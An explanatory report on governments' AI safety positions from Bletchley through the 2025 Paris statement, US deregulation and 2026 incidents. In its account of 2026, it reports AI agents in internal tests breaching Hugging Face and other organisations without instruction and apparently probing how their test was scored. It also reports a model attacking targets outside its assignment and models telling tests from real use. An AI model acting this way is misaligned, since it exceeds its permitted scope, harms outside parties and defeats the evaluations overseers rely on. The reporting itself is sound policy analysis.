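# National governments' positions on AI safety since the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

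## What a government's position on AI safety consists of

AI safety means preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Britain hosted the first international summit on it at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The first two summits produced broad agreement, but in Paris the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that about 60 governments endorsed. Since then, governments' statements about safety have only partly reflected their actions.

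### Where to read a position

The evidence for a government's position on AI safety is what its leaders say, what it signs, what it enacts and enforces, and what it funds or tests.

A speech is weak evidence of a government's position, because the speaker can take it back a month later. Signing a joint declaration is slightly stronger evidence, since allies and journalists will quote the text, but the declaration is a statement of intent that no court enforces, and nobody pays a fine for ignoring it. Refusing to sign is also informative, because signing would have created no enforceable duties. A law places duties on particular parties and usually gives an authority the power to check compliance and punish breaches. The European Union's AI Act is the main example in this field. Even a law can be weak evidence if its duties start years later or the authority has no staff. Funding and testing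 attract the least attention but can be the strongest evidence, because a government that pays engineers to probe a model for dangerous abilities presumably thinks they might find some.

The United States in 2026 shows how far these can diverge. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Shortly afterwards his government and China's announced a communication channel for AI incidents, which the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, likened to the Cold War line between the Kremlin and the White House. At home, officials had already intervened over individual models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners"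 because the government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier issued a directive asking Anthropic, a rival developer, to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities.

Judged by the speech alone, the United States would be classified as hands-off, though its two interventions alone might make it look like a cautious regulator. The speech and the interventions are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can refuse to be bound by other states and still hold back a model at home.

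### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a report and answer chemistry questions, while a narrow system does a single job. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also includes narrow systems with harmful capabilities. AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies agreed to six months later, covers only general-purpose models. A specialised biology model could therefore count as frontier AI for the governments at Bletchley but fall outside the companies' commitments.

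*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) contains the nearest thing to a shared glossary. It is the second edition in a series of scientific assessments commissioned by the Bletchley governments, the first of which appeared in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to it, along with an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The listed nominating countries include China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it draws on evidence from before December 2025, so it does not take the incidents of 2026 into account.

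Misuse, or malicious use, is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a fraudster uses one to produce fake messages or an intruder uses one to look for a security flaw in a hospital's software. A malfunction occurs when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, even if no one means harm.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable of this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence that a model is safe.

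An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues see large benefits for researchers and for organisations with little money. They also point out that a developer cannot recall the weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that nobody can monitor how people use the model on their own computers. A government without a leading AI company of its own may weigh these points differently from one that has several.

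A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain launched one during the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a model cannot block the model's release unless a law gives it that power.

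### Three senses of "safety"

Officials use the word in an extreme-risk sense, an everyday sense and a security sense, sometimes within a page of each other.

The everyday sense of AI safety covers harm that AI already does to ordinary people, such as biased hiring, loss of privacy and convincing fraud. The Bletchley Declaration addresses this sense first, in a passage on housing, employment, health and justice that calls for fairness, transparency and data protection. It then turns to the extreme-risk sense, describing "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI and a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or failures of control. The security sense covers threats to the state and the public, above all cyberattacks and weapons. American officials asked Anthropic to restrict its models on security grounds.

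Some risks belong to more than one of these categories. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is both an extreme risk and a security matter. Most people would call fraud an everyday harm, yet Bengio and colleagues kept it in an edition of their report that they had otherwise narrowed to "emerging risks", while they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Their report uses "systemic risks" for things like job losses and the weakening of human autonomy, whereas the AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

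Loss of control is the hardest risk to address for a government that treats AI safety as a security matter. Defence and intelligence ministries exist to deal with adversaries, and there is no adversary when a system causes damage without anyone directing it. Such a government may test thoroughly for how an enemy could use a model but much less for harm the model might cause unprompted.

Two ministers' forewords to the 2026 report extend the meaning of "safety" in another way, to include economic and social goals. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote of building trust so that people adopt AI and share in its prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, called safety and security "critical priorities" and tied safety, for India and the Global South, to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also described fair access to computing power and data as a need. Both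 ministers endorsed the same scientific exercise, but they would not necessarily spend money on the same things.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

On 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies in proportion to those risks, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the companies building the most powerful systems. The declaration contains no deadlines or sanctions.

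The summit also produced a narrower statement of support for working together on testing AI models. The UK government's chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU as supporters, along with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China is not on the list, although it had joined the agreement about what the dangers were.

The AI Seoul Summit widened the agenda and was more specific about severe risks. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. The Australian Government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. As examples of severe risk, the ministers gave a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group to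 obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China took part in the discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not among the signatories.

The companies' pledges were the most substantive part of the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would check whether a model had reached one. If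 no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise is strong, but its mechanism is weak because each company writes its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and the AGORA text allows a company to change its approach later if it publicly explains the change. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security firm ExtraHop, called the pledges "a classic case of empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

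The record since then is mixed. The list of signatories grew to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. But according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, without setting out a framework for severe risks.

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments made their own plan to identify AI risk thresholds with companies and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" ahead of the Paris summit. The statement did not oblige them to agree on a number or a test by February 2025, but many people expected Paris to settle the thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine ran the heading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France", and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said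 that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Speakers at the summit focused on the benefits of AI rather than its harms, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute took as a reason to doubt the future of the Seoul commitments.

### The events of 2026

A year after the Paris summit, the argument was still largely about what AI might do, but over the following months it shifted to what particular systems had done.

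The change began with AI capabilities. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR cautioned that its tasks do not support reliable measurements above that length. The estimate describes sustained independent work and does not directly measure hacking ability. But breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps over a long time, and the United States cited cyber ability when it restricted Mythos 5, a later Mythos model.

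Then, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. AI agents are programs that take actions on computers with little human oversight. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had been taking part in an internal test of hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

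METR investigated and reported on 26 August that the test had involved about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The Hindustan Times says the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be working out how the test was scored.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a restricted preview that the US government had requested. Officials had focused on who outside the company could use the model. The attack began two days after the release, but it came from the company's own testing, which a check on public release does not cover.

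In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, presented its view of the incident to the General Assembly. The panel defines loss of control as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July attack does not meet the stricter definition from February, since people did eventually stop it. It at least arguably meets the panel's definition, and the panel added that stopping one attack does not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. The Hindustan Times reported that Bengio recalled an old warning among researchers that people could lose control of a system if its goals differed from theirs, it was able to act on those goals, and nothing in its surroundings prevented it. This summer, he said, "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". Governments that disagree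 about whether a loss of control occurred in 2026 may do so partly because they define the term differently.

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one) had breached three real organisations during faulty tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. The same month Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of his government's agencies in June. The Center for AI Safety calls this the first known case of its kind against a government.

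On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety framework. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, reserving the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version without the OpenAI cyber safeguards that the public version has. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

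## The 2025 Paris statement and who refused to sign it

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. France brought more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. France also replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action", by which it mainly meant getting people and companies to use AI. The Paris statement, released on the second day, is short and non-binding, and a footnote restricts it to civil uses of AI.

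### What the signatories agreed to

Six priorities form the core of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Élysée, the French president's office, published. The signatories want more countries to have access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor ones. They want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and they want innovation without a few companies taking over the market. They also want AI to improve working life and be "sustainable for people and the planet", and they want governments to coordinate its international governance.

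Some of these priorities came with a project. To widen access, nine governments (Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India) launched a platform for "public interest AI", which would support shared digital tools and offer technical help with data, computing power and finance. The signatories also welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The observatories may produce useful research, but they don't require anyone to use less energy or protect jobs.

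The signatories reaffirmed a plan from the UN's Global Digital Compact to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. That panel gave the General Assembly its view of the Hugging Face attack in 2026. The statement does not specify what either body would do or when it would start.

The signatories also favoured open AI models, provided that these comply with each country's rules. They did not discuss the drawbacks of open-weight models.

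In a paragraph on trust near the end of the statement, the signatories said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning problems such as disinformation. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the promise on information integrity but complained that it came with no concrete measures.

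The Paris statement does not mention frontier AI, weapons, cyberattacks, deliberate misuse or loss of control. Fifteen months earlier, in the Bletchley Declaration, many of the same governments had written that substantial risks could arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that such risks were hard to predict because people do not fully understand what the models can do. They also agreed on further work, including on metrics and tools for testing models.

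The Paris signatories commended the Bletchley summit but did not take up those risks or that work. They did not mention the first *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the Paris summit, or propose any of the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) presented the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This is loosely accurate because the signatories praised both earlier meetings, but the Paris text does not describe the concerns raised at those meetings.

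### Who signed

China, India, Japan, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and every EU member, including France, signed the statement. Reports of the total range from 57 countries to 64 signatories.

Some of the confusion began with the Élysée's list. The version attached to the English statement has 73 entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57. The other 15 are organisations, including the UN, the OECD and Hugging Face. A corrected list appears in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) and in the English text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. It lists Estonia once, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two of the organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 58 countries and 60 signatories.

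The figure of 61 probably reflects late additions. On 11 February the Élysée said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed the figure of 61 to the Élysée. The best-supported count is 58 named countries plus two regional bodies, and perhaps three more countries joined within days. CSIS also gives 61, but as the total for countries and regional blocs together.

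Six of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 are missing from the Paris statement's 58 signatories: the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. The press took little notice of the last four, and some of them may have signed late or not got round to signing, rather than refused.

### Britain's reasons

Britain refused to sign the statement and explained why the same day. A government spokesperson said Britain "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

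Both complaints describe the text accurately. The governance passage commits governments to little more than further talks, and the English version uses the word "secure" but not "security". But the Bletchley Declaration, which came from a summit Britain hosted under a previous government, also doesn't mention national security or set out a detailed plan for global governance. Britain's objection makes more sense if ministers were unhappy that the Paris statement left out dangerous uses of AI, which Bletchley did cover. A British government source gave this reading some support, telling reporters that the Paris approach differed from the one at Bletchley and that Britain had been unable to amend particular language, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

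Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, gave Parliament a similar account in March. She wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that British negotiators had "worked hard" on wording that balanced opportunity with security, but "were not able to reach agreement on all parts of the declaration". She did not say which parts. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

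A defender of the government could fairly say that Britain objected to what the text left out, so a search for offending sentences would fail. But governments often sign incomplete texts, so this doesn't explain why Britain refused instead of signing and addressing the omissions elsewhere.

### America's reasons

The United States had not published an explanation for not signing when HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* appeared that week, so any account of its reasons has to rely on speeches and on people who spoke to reporters.

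Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. That is a weak objection to the statement, which regulates nothing. John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green of Oxford University point out in *The Paris AI Summit* that Vance also wanted AI to benefit workers and worried about large companies using regulation to keep out competitors. He would therefore have found little to object to in the statement's priorities on labour and market concentration.

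Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an official from a signatory country who attended the negotiations and said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS adds that they reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. All of these appear in the statement. International governance is one of its six priorities, its title includes "inclusive and sustainable", and the signatories asked for reflection on gender equality and linguistic diversity.

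The line on information integrity may have been another obstacle, though no report confirms it. In the same speech, Vance objected to governments stopping adults from reading an opinion that "the government thinks is misinformation" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Harm to information integrity was the only danger that the signatories explicitly called a risk, and Vance associated that concern with censorship.

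The United States may not have refused to sign because of any single phrase. A French commentary in Worldcrunch concluded that the problem was the worldview behind the statement more than its language, and a source close to the organisers told PYMNTS that they had expected the Americans to abstain. If so, France might not have secured the US signature by removing a few words. The evidence does support the view that the US government thought the text implied too much international governance, while the UK government complained that the text offered too little on the subject.

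### Did Britain follow Washington?

Many people thought at the time that Britain had followed the United States in refusing to sign. Reports that Britain would not sign came after the United States had reportedly raised concerns about the wording, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the refusal partly to "a strategic alignment with the US" and partly to Britain's existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Britain also had a motive to side with the United States, because it was trying to stay on good terms with President Trump, who had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, in part because it kept open opportunities to work with "our US partners".

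Downing Street denied it. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", a spokesperson told the BBC. A denial would be expected whether or not the claim was true, so it doesn't settle much. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the House of Lords the same two reasons on 26 February, and Twycross (2025) repeated them almost word for word in a letter of 24 July. The consistency of the British explanation doesn't settle much either, because Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, was presumably repeating a line that another department had written.

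Britain's conduct at the summit is better evidence that it had not simply adopted the American objections. It signed separate agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. If it had been following Washington, it would probably have avoided the sustainability agreement, since environmental language was reportedly among the American objections. Clark's account of long negotiations also suggests that Britain was trying to reach a text it could sign.

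Britain may well have had real objections and found it easier to act on them because the United States also refused. Refusing alongside the United States was less embarrassing than being the only major government to refuse, and it might please an ally. The amendments Britain proposed, and their dates, would largely show whether this is what happened. If British negotiators asked for stronger language on security weeks before the Americans objected, the claim that Britain followed Washington would look weak. Without those documents, the fairest conclusion is that alignment with the United States may have affected the decision, but nobody has shown that it was the reason.

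### The "missed opportunity"

Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted "greater focus and urgency" on the risks of AI. It asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the threat from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and from models acting autonomously. Anthropic sells frontier models and also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, so its complaint was not only about safety. But its safety requests were specific, and the summit statement includes none of them.

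The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. CSIS found that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. Researchers still discussed loss of control over AI at side events in Paris. Many companies had published safety frameworks, as they had committed to do in Seoul, but none presented its framework at the summit, where they preferred to show new products.

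Tasioulas and colleagues also put "missed opportunity" in their title, but their complaint was that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a shared approach to regulation, not that the summit had neglected safety. They welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and liked the statement's attention to human rights, sustainability and work.

The hosts linked the adoption of AI to trust in it. President Macron favoured cutting red tape, but according to Hallam, he added in his closing address that regulation was needed so that people would trust AI and not reject it as unreliable. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also promised less bureaucracy and said Europe's approach would emphasise innovation and open-source technology.

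The argument works well for everyday harms. A patient who has seen a diagnostic tool make bad mistakes will avoid it, so a hospital that wants people to accept AI has a reason to make it reliable. The argument works less well for frontier risks, because people can trust a dangerous model. Most users of a popular chatbot can't tell whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and they may be happy with it either way. A government that relies on trust to motivate safety therefore needs some other reason to test for dangers the public can't see. The Bletchley governments had given one, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face provided another.

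### What a signature shows

Governments with different policies could easily sign the non-binding Paris statement, so a signature reveals little about a government's position. The EU's 27 members are nearly half the signatories. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), their delegations had endorsed the statement unanimously by the evening of 6 February, before the summit opened. They had started voting only the day before, although they extended the procedure twice.

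China, for example, gave up little by signing. In its report on the signing, China Daily (2025) repeated the statement's call for AI that is "human rights-based". France and China mean different things by human rights, but both could sign because no one will check how either applies the phrase. Founding the public interest platform is better evidence of a government's position, because the nine founding governments took on a task. China, Japan and Canada signed the statement but were not among the nine.

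Refusing to sign causes a government more trouble than signing, because it annoys the host and attracts reporters. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI. A government that accepts that sort of criticism over a text with no legal force probably has a reason, but the list of signatories doesn't show what it was. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to refuse because the statement was too weak, and Britain's official explanation was similar. The United States apparently refused because the statement pointed towards global governance. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) put both governments under one headline, as if they had rejected safety itself, although the statement contained almost nothing about the most severe risks.

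What governments did later can help distinguish these explanations. A government that refused to sign because the text was too weak would be expected to take stronger action on its own. Twycross's letter restated Britain's ambition to legislate on AI, and passing a law would be such a step. A government that objected to global governance might still sign a declaration it found less threatening, and the United States did sign the New Delhi Declaration a year later. A government that signed because the text imposed no obligations would not need to take any further action.

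A government's priorities can also change soon after it signs a statement. France presided over the 2025 statement, which did not address frontier risks, but in November 2026 it led the 2026 Paris Call on AI safety and security.

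## The American argument for opportunity over safety

Vice President JD Vance's speech to the Paris summit contains much of the reasoning behind later American AI policy.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). American AI would remain "the gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. Excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". American AI would stay free from ideological bias, and nobody would turn it into a tool for censorship. He also predicted that AI would make workers more productive and better paid, and would never replace human beings, but offered no evidence for this. He promised American workers a say in major federal decisions.

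Vance treated safety mostly as a distraction, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Yet he also promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He therefore accepted that AI could be dangerous in the hands of foreign enemies, but rejected safety as a reason to regulate American developers.

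He warned Europe that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act obliges these companies to police "so-called misinformation", and that small firms face endless legal costs under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lead some to block European users. Neither is an AI law, so his examples are weak evidence of what rules for frontier models would cost.

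He also warned governments against buying from authoritarian states. He didn't name China in that passage, but he mentioned subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said partnering with such regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". A European minister in the audience could take the two warnings together as advice to regulate less and buy American technology.

The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes a widening three-way rift over AI. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, offers a kinder reading, in which Vance gave Europe room to change course. The transcript supports both readings, since he also said that America wanted to partner with everyone in the room. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce,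 which represents American businesses, praised the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, in a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Biden's order did not paralyze the industry. It had been in force for more than a year when Trump revoked it, and a few weeks later Vance told the Paris summit that America led the world in AI.

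The White House turned the speech into a programme in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation in which Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's headings, as listed on the government's AI website, begin with "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" and later include investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and a plan to "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the output it does, and robustness is the ability to keep working properly under attack or in unusual conditions. Researchers who worry about loss of control want funding for the same subjects.

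The evaluation proposals address both reliability and danger. On reliability, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions new measurement methods and guidelines for federal agencies that test their own AI systems. On danger, Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, singled out the section that gives CAISI the job of testing frontier models, and quoted its warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

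These passages are the best evidence that the administration did not simply ignore risk. But they are recommendations, and they differ from Biden's approach mainly in who has to act. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, not to private companies. Biden had required developers to report their results, whereas Trump's officials proposed that the government study the models itself. Bullock, who liked much of the plan, thought its value would depend on what agencies did with it.

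### The order against state laws

With Biden's order gone, many of the rules the industry still complained about were state rules. Congress was the first to try pre-emption, which is federal action that blocks or overrides state rules. It put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

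Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He justified the order by arguing that start-ups would struggle to comply with 50 different regimes, that some states were pushing developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states' laws had effects beyond their borders.

A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits, federal funding and agency rulings. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and states with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs". Trump also asked his advisers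 to draft a bill pre-empting state AI laws, but told them to exempt those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

Colorado was the main target. Its 2024 law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, schooling and healthcare. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming among other things that the law would force it to alter the output of its model Grok, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. It argued that the law breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination in favour of diversity (CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes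 in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). Brenner (2026) thought this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order (*Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*).

No court ever ruled on Colorado's original AI law. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The FTC did not vote to seek comments on its statement until 1 July, more than three months late, and it used the Colorado law as an example even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to pre-empt state law.

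The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, because Brenner mentions that efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way. xAI has done less well in California, where a district court refused to suspend a law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. The company appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's defense of the decision. Both disputes concern everyday harms and disclosure, not catastrophic risk.

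### Do early rules slow a young industry?

The policies rest on five claims: early rules slow a young industry; slowing down lets China take the lead; the leader sets the terms for everyone else; existing law can deal with the harms; and large firms support regulation to shut out rivals. The first three are steps in a single argument, so the case weakens if any of them is false. The last two are replies to people who want new rules anyway.

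Complying with many laws is costly, especially for small firms. Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gives the example of online safety laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data companies need to carry them out. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and does not test them.

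Supporters of frontier safety laws answer that their bills leave small firms alone. A proposed law in Utah, HB 286, applied only to developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used, and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would be far below these thresholds. Trump's own order also weakens his side's case, because in it he credited his policies with trillions of dollars of investment in the same year that the states enacted those 131 laws.

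Schruers could fairly reply that investment might have been higher without the laws, that many of them had not yet taken effect, and that Colorado's law covered ordinary employers as well as developers. The claim is plausible for broad laws like Colorado's but weak for narrow laws on frontier models.

### China and the value of a lead

Trump's order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy". If two rivals are close, a short delay could change who is ahead, and no American law can make China accept the same delay. But the size of the delay matters, and a company that must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents can keep training its next model while it does the paperwork.

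The administration's conduct also makes it harder to believe that a small slowdown would be intolerable. In December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chip sales add directly to a rival's computing power, so they threaten the American lead more obviously than a California reporting rule does, though a defender of the sales might argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

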